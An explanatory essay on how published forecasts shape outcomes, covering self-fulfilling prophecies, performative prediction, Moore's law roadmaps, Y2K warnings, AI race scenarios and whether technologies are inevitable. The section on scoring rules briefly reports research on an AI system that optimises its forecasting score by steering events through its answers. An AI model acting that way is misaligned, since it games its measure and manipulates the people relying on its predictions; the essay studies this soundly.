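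In *The Enduring Quest for the Future and Its Consequences for Scientific Inquiry*, Hausstein (2020) argues that scientific accounts of probable futures also influence what people regard as desirable, or even as open for discussion. In *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context*, Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026) call decisions about which futures are desirable "constitutive" of innovation.

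These arguments are convincing about how people develop and promote technologies, but they don't show that every forecast contains a recommendation. An engineer who chooses to build robot taxis instead of trams has made a value judgement. Someone predicting what the engineer will build only has to know about that judgement, and can allow for it just as they would for the government's choice of policy. A company's forecast can be both an attempt to win support and a claim that turns out to be true or false.

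Barkett tested these ideas on two essays from 2024 by the heads of rival AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI published *The Intelligence Age*, about 1,000 words long, in September, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace*, about 10,000 words long, in October. Barkett found the same four rhetorical moves in both. Altman and Amodei distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. They present AI as the next stage of human history, admit to risks without letting them change the overall picture, and make their companies seem essential while hardly mentioning them.

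Some of the examples are persuasive. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, but then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan. Altman places the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, as if its arrival were certain. Yet he also writes that the path there is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", which suggests that its arrival depends partly on what people want.

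The study is a close reading of two texts. Barkett acknowledges that it has no evidence about whether readers believed the essays and doesn't assess whether the predictions are accurate. Barkett also accepts that the companies might have copied each other or responded to the same market pressures, but argues that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A bigger problem is that it is hard to see how an optimistic essay could escape the diagnosis. Admitting risks can count as absorbing criticism, and leaving out the company can count as making it seem indispensable. Barkett does propose testing whether an author's caveats narrow the claims that follow. Amodei's essay partly passes this test, since it lists five things that would limit what AI could achieve, such as the speed of experiments in the physical world. Barkett calls this a real analytical effort but thinks it mainly makes the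 predictions look carefully reasoned. In a fairer test, other people would apply the four categories to essays by AI companies and by independent forecasters, without knowing who wrote which.

What the study does show is that both essays mix predictions with ideas about what is good. In many cases a reader can still take them apart:

| Claim in the essay | What it would take to check it | Value judgement involved |
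|---|---|---|
| Altman: "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now" | A measure of how good a life is, and a date | What makes a life good |
| Amodei: powerful AI could bring 50–100 years of biological progress in 5–10 years | A list of discoveries that would count, and a date for when powerful AI exists | Which discoveries are worth most |
| Amodei: liberal democracy could triumph permanently ("eternal 1991") | A definition of democracy and a date, since nobody can observe "permanently" | That liberal democracy is the best system |

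The biological claim could fairly easily become a proper conditional forecast, and someone who dislikes Anthropic could estimate its probability. Altman's claim is much harder to turn into a forecast, because "can" commits him to very little and people disagree about what makes a life better.

Readers also have reason to be cautious about predictions from Altman and Amodei, who benefit if investors and governments believe them. Todd found that company leaders tended to expect advances in AI too early. But these leaders also have some control over the result, like the minister who will decide whether to allow robot taxis. When they predict what their companies will build, they are partly announcing their plans. An independent forecaster should treat those plans as evidence, along with the companies' budgets and past delays, and can do so while hoping the plans fail.

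## Does publishing a forecast change what happens?

If a newspaper reports that robot taxis will probably arrive by 2045, investors may respond by putting more money into taxi software, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. A drivers' union may respond by campaigning for a ban, which makes it less likely. A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if publishing it helps to make it true, and *self-defeating* if publishing it helps to make it false.

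The American sociologist Robert Merton made the first idea famous in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932 and a rumour that it could not pay its depositors. Banks never keep enough cash to repay everyone at once, so when enough depositors believed the rumour and queued for their money, the bank failed. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton also gave the example of two countries that believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms in self-defence, sees the other's weapons as a threat and arms further, until the expectation of war helps to cause one.

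Merton counted a prophecy as self-fulfilling only if it was false at the start, as the rumour about the bank was. The mistake is hard to notice because whoever spread the rumour can point to the failed bank as proof.

The story is plausible, but it doesn't show how common such cases are. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) reviewed the evidence on American bank runs and found that a run could force a sound bank to suspend withdrawals. But there was little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks, even in the Chicago panic of 1932. The banks that failed were already in worse condition than those that survived. Large depositors knew more about a bank's finances, and their confidence helped solvent banks survive.

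Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy is whether the outcome would have differed if people had believed something else. The best way to find out is to change the belief and keep everything else the same. Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts did this on a music website that showed users how often other people had downloaded each song. Partway through, they secretly reversed the ranking. The songs at the bottom then gained downloads and those at the top lost them, but the very best songs gradually climbed back. Downloads therefore depended on both the song itself and how popular people believed it was. Nobody can run such an experiment on the arrival of a major technology, so claims that forecasts brought one about usually rest on weaker evidence.

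### Can a published forecast still be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would react to them and change the result. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon did so in a paper on election polls. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the 1954 argument.

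Let p be the published forecast of the share of households that will use robot taxis, and let R(p) be the share that will use them once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if:

R(p) = p

Suppose that a fifth of households would use the taxis whatever anyone published, and that publicity adds half of the published figure:

R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

If the forecaster publishes 0.2, adoption will be 0.3, so the forecast is too low. If the forecaster publishes 0.4, adoption will be 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the forecast comes true.

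Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one such figure exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes adoption jump. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and adoption up the side, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. Adoption can't be below 0 or above 1, so the curve for R starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. Mathematicians call a point where the curve meets the diagonal a *fixed point*.

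This proves that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If publicity had only half the effect assumed above, publishing 0.4 would lead to adoption of 0.3, and the correct figure would be about 0.27. The size of the reaction is uncertain even for election polls, which researchers have studied for decades. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) notes that published studies disagree about how strongly polls draw voters towards the leading or trailing party.

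When the same situation keeps recurring, a forecaster can find the fixed point by trial and error, using each result as the next forecast. In the example, publishing 0 gives 0.2, publishing 0.2 gives 0.3, and publishing 0.3 gives 0.35, with the error halving each time. This fails if people react too strongly. Suppose people avoid a road when they expect traffic, so the share of drivers who use it is 1 − p. The correct forecast is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.2 will see 0.8, publish that the next day and see 0.2 again. Technology forecasters can't use trial and error in this way, because a technology arrives only once.

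Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose everyone adopts the taxis if the forecast is below 0.5, because they expect empty roads, and nobody does otherwise. A forecast of 0.3 leads to adoption of 1, and a forecast of 0.7 leads to adoption of 0, so every forecast is wrong. Large groups rarely behave like this, because different people change their minds at different points, but a single official may. If a minister will ban the taxis as soon as the official forecast reaches 50 per cent, a small change in the forecast can reverse the result. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) also found that a correct public prediction may not exist in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data. Morgenstern was wrong to think that people's reactions must make a public forecast fail, but the 1954 results don't guarantee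 that one can succeed.

In other cases more than one forecast would be correct. Suppose companies will build depots and charging points for robot taxis only if they expect plenty of customers. The share of households using the taxis will be 0.1 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0.9 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both come true, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, and a forecaster whom everyone believes is choosing between the two outcomes.

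This is an exception to the claim that one can forecast a technology without judging whether it should arrive. The forecaster could report that adoption will be low if companies expect it to be low, and high if they expect it to be high. The city council could then decide whether to guarantee the depots.

A forecast can fulfil itself only if people believe the forecaster and a large majority of them do what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers" and those who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits.

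### Forecasters who can steer the outcome

Computer scientists took up this problem because software now makes predictions about millions of people and acts on those predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, when a video site predicts that someone will like a video, it shows the video more prominently, which makes the person more likely to watch it.

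A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a smaller error on the data people produce in response to it. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest error when each model is tested on the data people would produce in response to that model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model helps create never gives its owner a reason to change it.

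In the example with two correct forecasts, a company that started with a forecast of 0.1 would see adoption of 0.1 every year and think it had discovered how popular robot taxis were. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning algorithms ends up at stable predictions. Software could therefore settle on one of several self-confirming outcomes without anyone choosing it.

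A stable forecast can also be a poor one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which the chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the published figure if that figure is 50 per cent or less, and one point lower if it is more. No single figure is exactly right, but a forecaster who picks at random between 50 per cent and slightly more will be right on average, and almost perfectly calibrated. Perdomo proved that forecasters can achieve something similar however people react. Yet the forecasts in the example are no more informative than a coin toss, with an average Brier score of about 0.25. If the forecaster published 0 per cent instead, the event would have a 1 per cent chance, and the average score would be 0.01.

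The Brier score therefore no longer rewards honesty when publication affects the event. Suppose the chance that a council permits robot taxis is 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is now the published probability. The expected score is then:

(p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)) = 0.2 + 0.1p

The honest forecast, 0.4, has an expected score of 0.24. A forecast of 0 has a better expected score, 0.20, because it makes the council's decision easier to predict, although the forecaster knows that the real chance would be 20 per cent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study the same problem for an AI system that tries to get the best forecasting score and can influence events through its answers. One remedy is to seal forecasts until after the event, but then nobody can use them.

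### Moore's law as a timetable

Moore's law is the standard example of a technology forecast that people made come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year for at least ten years. The prediction rested on five data points and proved quite accurate. In 1975 Moore changed the rate to a doubling every two years, and journalists often reported it as every 18 months. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by 1,024, doubling every two years by 32, and doubling every 18 months by about 100. Mollick (2006) argues in *Establishing Moore's Law* that the law seems so accurate partly because people kept revising it.

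There is good reason to think that a shared forecast could speed up chipmaking. Each new generation of chips needs lenses, chemicals and machines from many companies, all ready at about the same time. A supplier has no customers if it finishes early and may lose them if it finishes late. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* describes the view that these companies, which Palacio-Vera would call trackers, need a common target because they can't fully see one another's plans.

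The chip industry turned the trend into a timetable in the 1990s, as Flamm (2009) describes in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*. In 1992 SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, set out to cut the time between generations from three years to two. Chipmakers and their suppliers drew up *roadmaps* listing what each generation would need, by when, and which unsolved problems might stop it. The first official national roadmap, in 1994, kept the three-year gap, but the next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap adopted a two-year gap. Some people in the industry later called for a slower pace to improve profits, but no firm could easily slow down when its rivals might not.

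This is evidence that coordination helped, but not a clear case of a self-fulfilling forecast. The dates in the 1994 roadmap were too late, so publishing them didn't make them come true. The two-year pace began as a goal, which makes it closer to a design than a forecast. Flamm, who helped devise American policy on SEMATECH as a government official, also accepts that growing competition contributed.

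Flamm's price figures suggest other causes as well. Adjusted for quality, microprocessor prices fell about 40 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and about 62 per cent a year over the next four years. But the roadmap is unlikely to explain why the price of power transistors, which don't depend on the newest manufacturing processes, also started to fall much faster, at about 10 per cent a year instead of less than 1 per cent.

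Several explanations of the longer trend don't need a self-fulfilling forecast. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* reports an argument that the cost of an electronic switch has followed a steady learning curve since the days of vacuum tubes. Moore's 1965 prediction can't have caused any fall in cost before then. Physics helped too, because smaller transistors were cheaper, and for decades they were also faster and used less power. A chapter in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) reported no major physical limit for at least another 15 years. Economists quoted in ICLE's *Geoffrey Manne on Semiconductor Competition and the Economics of Moore’s Law* emphasise rivalry, since the rising cost of factories forces firms into repeated races.

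A timetable was not enough to keep chipmakers on schedule once the physics became harder. Intel planned to sell chips from its "10-nanometre" process by about 2016, but did not make them in large numbers until 2019.

Comparison with other industries also suggests that the roadmaps played a limited role. Flamm wrote that no other global high-technology industry coordinated in such detail, yet solar cells and batteries have also become steadily cheaper for decades. An industry can therefore improve steadily without a roadmap, though the roadmaps may help explain why chips improved so much faster. The evidence reasonably supports the claim that coordination shortened the time between chip generations in the late 1990s, but it gives much less support to the claim that Moore's prediction caused half a century of progress.

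### How should anyone score a warning?

People who issue warnings usually hope to be wrong. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, its people repent, and the city survives. Medical predictions are often meant to avert harm too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that someone will develop a condition early enough to prevent it, and distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to influence events.

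The year-2000 computer bug is a modern example. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the 1990s engineers warned that this might disrupt banks, power stations and air traffic, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, although there were some failures. A computer error in Sheffield, for example, gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

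Suppose a forecaster had said in 1996 that there was a 60 per cent chance the Y2K bug would cause major disruption if nobody made repairs. Scored as an ordinary forecast, this gets a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent. But the forecast was conditional, and people did make repairs, so the quiet New Year doesn't refute it. However, anyone can offer this excuse after a false alarm. If every warning that prompts action is immune to criticism, the most alarming forecasters will never have to admit a mistake.

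A better warning would give separate probabilities for what happens with and without action, as well as the chance that people will act. Suppose the forecaster had put the chance of disruption at 60 per cent without repairs and 5 per cent with them, and had thought it 90 per cent likely that people would make the repairs. The overall forecast would be:

(0.9 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.105

After a quiet New Year, this 10.5 per cent forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.01. Judges can also score the forecast that people would make the repairs. They can't score the 60 per cent directly, but they can look for other evidence about it.

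The year-2000 bug left unusually good evidence of this kind. Engineers set computers' clocks forward and found that many programs failed, so the fault was real. Some countries and small businesses did little to fix it. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending was unnecessary because these places also had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that many of them relied less on computers or benefited from software that other people had already fixed. Most likely, many repairs were necessary but predictions of general collapse were exaggerated.

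Acting on an accurate warning can waste money if the repairs cost more than the damage they prevent, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the forecaster was right to issue the warning.

### Does forecasting an AI race make one more likely?

A current dispute about AI closely parallels Merton's example of war. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI development. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the group had paid to criticise drafts, argued that the scenario could be counterproductive. One of his objections was that it treats a race between the two countries as the default and makes trust between them look naive.

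Ngo expects AI to disrupt politics in both countries well before it surpasses humans at everything, and thinks this disruption will make their leaders cautious. On this view, the countries need not race unless talk of a race convinces them that they must. Ngo believes this has already happened among American AI companies. Ngo accepts that the two countries might still race each other into disaster, and so claims only that forecasters could make this more likely.

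Ngo's historical example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Ngo says that von Neumann relied on abstract game theory, overlooked the many things that held both sides back, and so contributed to a self-fulfilling prophecy. The example shows that a clever person can dangerously misjudge what rivals will do, but it doesn't show that such misjudgments tend to come true, because the war never came. Ngo also argues that domestic conflicts stopped the United States from racing as hard as it could in the Cold War, but one example, the Vietnam War, was itself partly a product of that rivalry.

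The forecasters' scenario partly answers this itself, since it recommends an agreement to end the race. It also considers starting with domestic regulation, though Ngo complains that it does so only in an aside. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, replied that he was sympathetic to Ngo's criticisms but denied that the group had uncritically assumed a sudden leap in AI capabilities. He defended his forecasting record and pointed out that companies were already using AI to speed up AI research.

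That disagreement matters to the argument about the race because if the leading country could soon gain a decisive advantage, both countries have a strong reason to race whatever anyone publishes. If AI's effects arrive more gradually, they have less reason to race, and their expectations about each other matter more. In Palacio-Vera's terms, Ngo thinks the two governments may be trackers, each of which would hold back if it expected the other to. A forecast that both governments believed could then determine whether they raced or held back, much as a forecast could determine whether adoption was 0.1 or 0.9 in the taxi example.

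A forecast could also have the opposite effect and help prevent what it predicts. A vivid account of a disastrous race might frighten governments into an agreement, as warnings about the year-2000 bug led to repairs. Both effects are plausible, and it would take evidence to show which is larger.

*AI 2027* can't have started the AI rivalry between the United States and China, because it did not appear until April 2025. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The forecast may still have strengthened the rivalry. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read it, and in the same interview he worried about pausing AI development if China did not. But he may have held that view before reading the forecast.

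Researchers could get better evidence with an experiment. They could give some officials a scenario that treats a race as the default, give others one in which both countries hold back, and ask each group whether it would support an agreement. A difference between the groups' answers would show that such forecasts can influence opinion, though not that they change policy. In the meantime, forecasters could publish two probabilities of a race, one assuming each government expects the other to race and one assuming each expects restraint. If the two were far apart, readers would learn that a race depends partly on what the governments believe about each other.

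## Does every technology that can be built get built?

An *inevitability claim* is the claim that a technology will arrive whatever anyone decides. If this is true of robot taxis, a city council has no reason to debate whether to allow them. It can only prepare, by choosing depot sites and helping drivers retrain. Many inevitability claims draw on *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it.

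Calling a technology inevitable is a stronger claim than calling it highly probable, because it means the technology will be built even if governments try to stop it.

### Simultaneous invention

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to make aluminium in 1886. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas thought an invention was inevitable once its preconditions were in place. Given boats and steam engines, somebody was going to build a steamboat. But they also thought nobody could predict what the inventions would be, so their theory is not much help to forecasters.

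A list of coincidences doesn't show how common they are. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed several attempts to count them. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implied that rivals got there first on about 2.5 per cent of research projects. Among American patent applications, the share with a simultaneous rival was only about 0.02 per cent. If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is r each year, the chance that nobody makes it in n years is:

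(1 − r)^n

If an idea that its discoverer drops has a 2.5 per cent chance each year of being found by someone else, it has a 60 per cent chance of remaining undiscovered for twenty years. However, Clancy found that researchers crowd into problems they can already see are important. If that raises the annual chance of rediscovery to 10 per cent, the chance that the idea remains undiscovered for twenty years falls to 12 per cent.

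If Alexander Graham Bell had given up on the telephone, someone else would almost certainly have invented it. But this doesn't show that a society couldn't have refused it, because a second inventor can replace the first only if the law allows both to work. Ogburn and Thomas listed only things that people invented, so we can't use their list to count the things people could have built but chose not to.

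### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) put the case for inevitability more carefully, in what he called the *technological completion conjecture*. He wrote that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic ...".

Bostrom argues that progress in other areas makes neglected technologies easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. For example, sequencing the first human genome took an international project 13 years and roughly $3 billion, but a single laboratory can now sequence one in days for under $1,000.

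The conjecture is weaker than it may sound. It sets no date and covers broad capabilities rather than particular machines, and Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability without ever using it. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* drops the words "important basic" and extends the claim to every physically possible capability, which is much harder to defend.

Bostrom also explains how the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continued, for example because a ban on it worked permanently.

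A ban is hard to maintain for ever. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone, somewhere, will build a forbidden device. If that yearly chance never falls, the chance that the device has been built is about 10 per cent after ten years, 40 per cent after fifty and more than 99 per cent after five hundred. If it instead halves every decade, because inspectors get better or people lose interest, the chance that the device will ever be built is only about 18 per cent.

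Competition is the main reason to expect that someone will break a ban. Bostrom (2009) argued in a shorter essay, also titled *The Future of Humanity*, that when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. Companies that hold back can also lose customers to competitors. The argument is strongest for technologies that give their owners a large advantage, and weaker if rivals can make an agreement and check that everyone is keeping it.

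### The American supersonic airliner

In the early 1960s, people had good reasons to think supersonic airliners were inevitable. A DC-3 cruised at about 200 miles an hour in 1936, and a Boeing 707 at about 600 in 1958. If speeds had tripled again over the next 22 years, airliners would have reached 1,800 miles an hour by 1980, about the speed Boeing later planned for its supersonic design.

The United States also faced foreign competition. Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde, and the Soviet Union was working on the Tu-144. John Marion Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, records that President Kennedy announced an American programme in June 1963, a day after the airline Pan Am ordered Concordes. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Supersonic Transport*, write that the industry and the government were generally convinced that supersonic transport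 was "the next inevitable advance in commercial aviation".

Forecasters disagreed more about the market. The Federal Aviation Administration, which ran the programme, expected airlines to buy about 500 of the aircraft by 1990, but many of its forecasts assumed that the aircraft would be allowed to fly supersonically over land. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy's proposal used, had found "no economic justification" for the programme. Airlines ordered 122, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State.

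That was doubtful because of the sonic boom. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that sounds like an explosion to people in a strip tens of miles wide along its whole supersonic route. In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. At the end, 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with them, but more than 15,000 people had complained. In 1968 the programme's director still predicted that the public would come to accept the noise.

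Kennedy had named three dangers that might justify stopping: technical problems that engineers could not solve, poor economics, and too much disturbance from the sonic boom. All three got worse. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but had to abandon the swinging wings because the machinery was too heavy. The planned weight rose from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and a heavier aircraft makes a louder boom. One official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

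In 1969 President Nixon commissioned two reviews of the American supersonic airliner programme, and both were unfavourable. A government panel doubted that Concorde would be viable, which undermined the argument from foreign competition. A group of outside experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the programme. Nixon continued it anyway, saying that he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport. Kennedy had set sensible conditions for stopping the programme but had not required anyone to apply them.

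By then opponents had organised. William Shurcliff, who worked at a Harvard-MIT physics laboratory, had co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it in his spare time. Critics also warned of damage to the ozone layer, and Garwin told Congress that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise at an airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted by 217 to 203 to stop funding the aircraft, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. The House tried to revive it in May, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37, as The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971) reported. The government had spent nearly a billion dollars on the aircraft.

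Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress in 1974 to find out why it had changed its mind. He concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental objections would have been enough alone. The members were answering three years after the vote and may have recalled the reasons that reflected best on them. But his conclusion is plausible because the two kinds of objection were connected. If the public would not tolerate sonic booms over land, airlines could use the aircraft on fewer routes and would buy fewer of them. Hugh Scott, the Republican leader in the Senate, told Bell that concessions to environmental complaints had made the economics worse.

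Some supporters thought the vote would only hand the market to foreigners. Senator Howard Cannon thought the supersonic airliner was inevitable and the only question was who would build it. Concorde entered service in 1976, but only 14 ever flew for airlines, all for British Airways and Air France. No American airline bought one. The Tu-144 made 55 scheduled passenger flights. Concorde retired in 2003, after a fatal crash in 2000, a fall in passenger numbers and rising maintenance costs.

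Cannon was right that someone would build a supersonic airliner, but wrong that the United States would suffer for not building one. Concorde used too much fuel and carried too few people to threaten Boeing, which sold more than a thousand of its slower 747s. Airliners today fly no faster than the 707 did. According to Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, the cancellation of Boeing's supersonic airliner and two military aircraft ended half a century of rising speeds and altitudes.

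### Human cloning and nuclear power

Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many people expected a cloned human baby to follow soon. In 2001 the fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos said they planned to produce one within about two years. Nobody has yet shown that they have cloned a human baby, although researchers in Shanghai reported two cloned monkeys in 2018.

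Values mattered more for human reproductive cloning than for the supersonic airliner, since dozens of countries have banned it and most people disapprove of it. But the technology was also unreliable. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals die early or have serious defects, which is a strong moral reason not to try it on a child. There was also little to gain, because infertile couples usually have other options and a country would not need to catch up if its rivals cloned babies. Restraint has lasted for decades in this case, but it has not faced strong competition, so we don't know whether it would survive.

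In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast about 1,000 American nuclear reactors by 2000, but there were only 104. Part of the error came from demand for electricity, which had been growing by about 7 per cent a year. At that rate it would have grown sixfold between 1973 and 2000, but it only doubled. If nuclear power had supplied the share of electricity that forecasters expected, slower growth in demand alone would have cut the number of reactors to about a third of the forecast. High interest rates, construction delays and rising costs account for much of the rest.

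Public opposition contributed to the decline in American reactor orders, but it is hard to say how much, because stricter safety rules also raised costs. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island can't have started the decline, since utilities had already stopped ordering reactors. Values were clearly decisive in Austria, where the government had finished building a nuclear power station but never opened it because voters narrowly rejected it in a 1978 referendum. France chose nuclear power and eventually got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors.

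### How common is restraint?

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, gave many more examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). They include geoengineering, human genetic modification and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators prohibited human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace argued that people often hold back from valuable technologies, sometimes without any treaty, so it is a mistake to assume that nobody could slow down AI. AI Impacts later began to collect cases of "resisted technological temptations", in which people had strong incentives to pursue a technology but did not.

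These examples refute the claim that people always build whatever would be useful. But they can't show how often restraint succeeds, because Grace was looking for cases of it, just as Ogburn and Thomas were looking for simultaneous inventions. To get an unbiased estimate, a researcher would list technologies that looked feasible and valuable at some date, then count how many had been built fifty years later.

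Weapons are a harder test because they can give a country a decisive advantage, and the record is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which fits the competition argument. But Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and even now only nine do. Alliances, treaties, threats and cost helped dissuade many others that could have built them.

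### Eventually, or by a certain date?

Arguments about inevitability often confuse the claim that someone will build a technology eventually with the claim that it will be in wide use by a certain date:

| Technology | Has anyone, anywhere, built it? | Forecast with a date and a scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | Yes: Concorde and the Tu-144 | About 500 sold by 1990 | 14 Concordes in airline service |
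| Nuclear power | Yes, since the 1950s | About 1,000 American reactors by 2000 | 104 |
| Cloned human baby | Not as far as anyone has shown | One within about two years of 2001 | None |

The arguments from simultaneous invention and the completion conjecture support only the claim that technologies that can be built will be built eventually. Yet most policy depends on dates and numbers. A council that expects robot taxis in 2030 should help drivers retrain now. If it expects them in 2070, it has less reason to, because most of today's drivers will have retired by then.

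Supersonic airliners may still become common. The American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, and in June President Trump ordered the FAA to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land, which dated from the early 1970s. If such airliners are everywhere by 2050, millions of people will still have had decades without sonic booms, though someone will probably say that Congress merely delayed the inevitable.

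Delay is worth less if a technology could do permanent harm whenever it arrives. If a weapon would kill everyone, postponing it from 2040 to 2060 gives people another twenty years, but the delay saves later generations only if people use that time to find a defence or a lasting way to prevent the weapon's use.

### Is AI inevitable?

Some people make the stronger kind of claim about AI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish those who think AI will certainly transform society from those, like Bostrom, who think it probably will. They put Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Sam Altman in the first group. Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1983 that runaway technological change was inevitable even though nobody could yet predict how it would happen. Altman, of OpenAI, called the coming future "unstoppable" in 2021.

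According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who expects human-level AI soon has to argue for three claims: that machines can be intelligent and we could recognise it, that long-run historical patterns will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. They can call it inevitable only if they are certain of all three. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 73 per cent sure of the conclusion.

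This requires more than is necessary in one respect, because AI could transform society without improving exponentially for ever. Some of the doubts Fisher and Severini report have also become less convincing. They quote the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI systems which learn from human examples will not outperform humans, but AI agents have since solved a Millennium Prize problem.

The argument that AI is inevitable also needs a fourth premise, that no government or group of governments could prevent companies from building it. Better evidence of what AI can do does not establish this. Vinge tried to justify the premise in 1993 by arguing that the advantages of superhuman AI were so great that people would do anything to get it first. Fisher and Severini reply that if AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believe it is, which would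 make the claim a self-fulfilling forecast.

People who call AI inevitable have several answers to examples like the supersonic airliner. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that another then takes over, so progress continues overall. Aircraft stopped getting faster, but video calls let people meet without flying. This argument supports the general trend, but doesn't show that any particular technology will arrive. Bostrom asks sceptics whether they doubt that a technology is feasible at all or only that it will come soon, and whether they would still rule it out in ten thousand years. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says a technology will never arrive, but it doesn't support predictions that one will arrive in a particular decade.

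Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, gives a stronger answer in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception to the rule that technologies spread, because they are enormously expensive and difficult to build. AI, by contrast, is useful to almost everyone, and software is easy to copy. This is a good reason to expect less restraint over AI than over Concorde, which hardly anyone needed. But it applies best to existing models. Training the most advanced new ones takes huge data centres and chips that few companies can make, and governments can regulate both.

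In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that even opponents in the AI debate share a belief in a fixed future. They compared one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, warns that AI will probably wipe out humanity unless governments agree to halt it. The investor Marc Andreessen promises abundance if regulators stay out of the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities gain power over it. Each treats the outcome as settled unless people adopt its remedy, and Oldenburg and Papyshev think this hides other options from policymakers.

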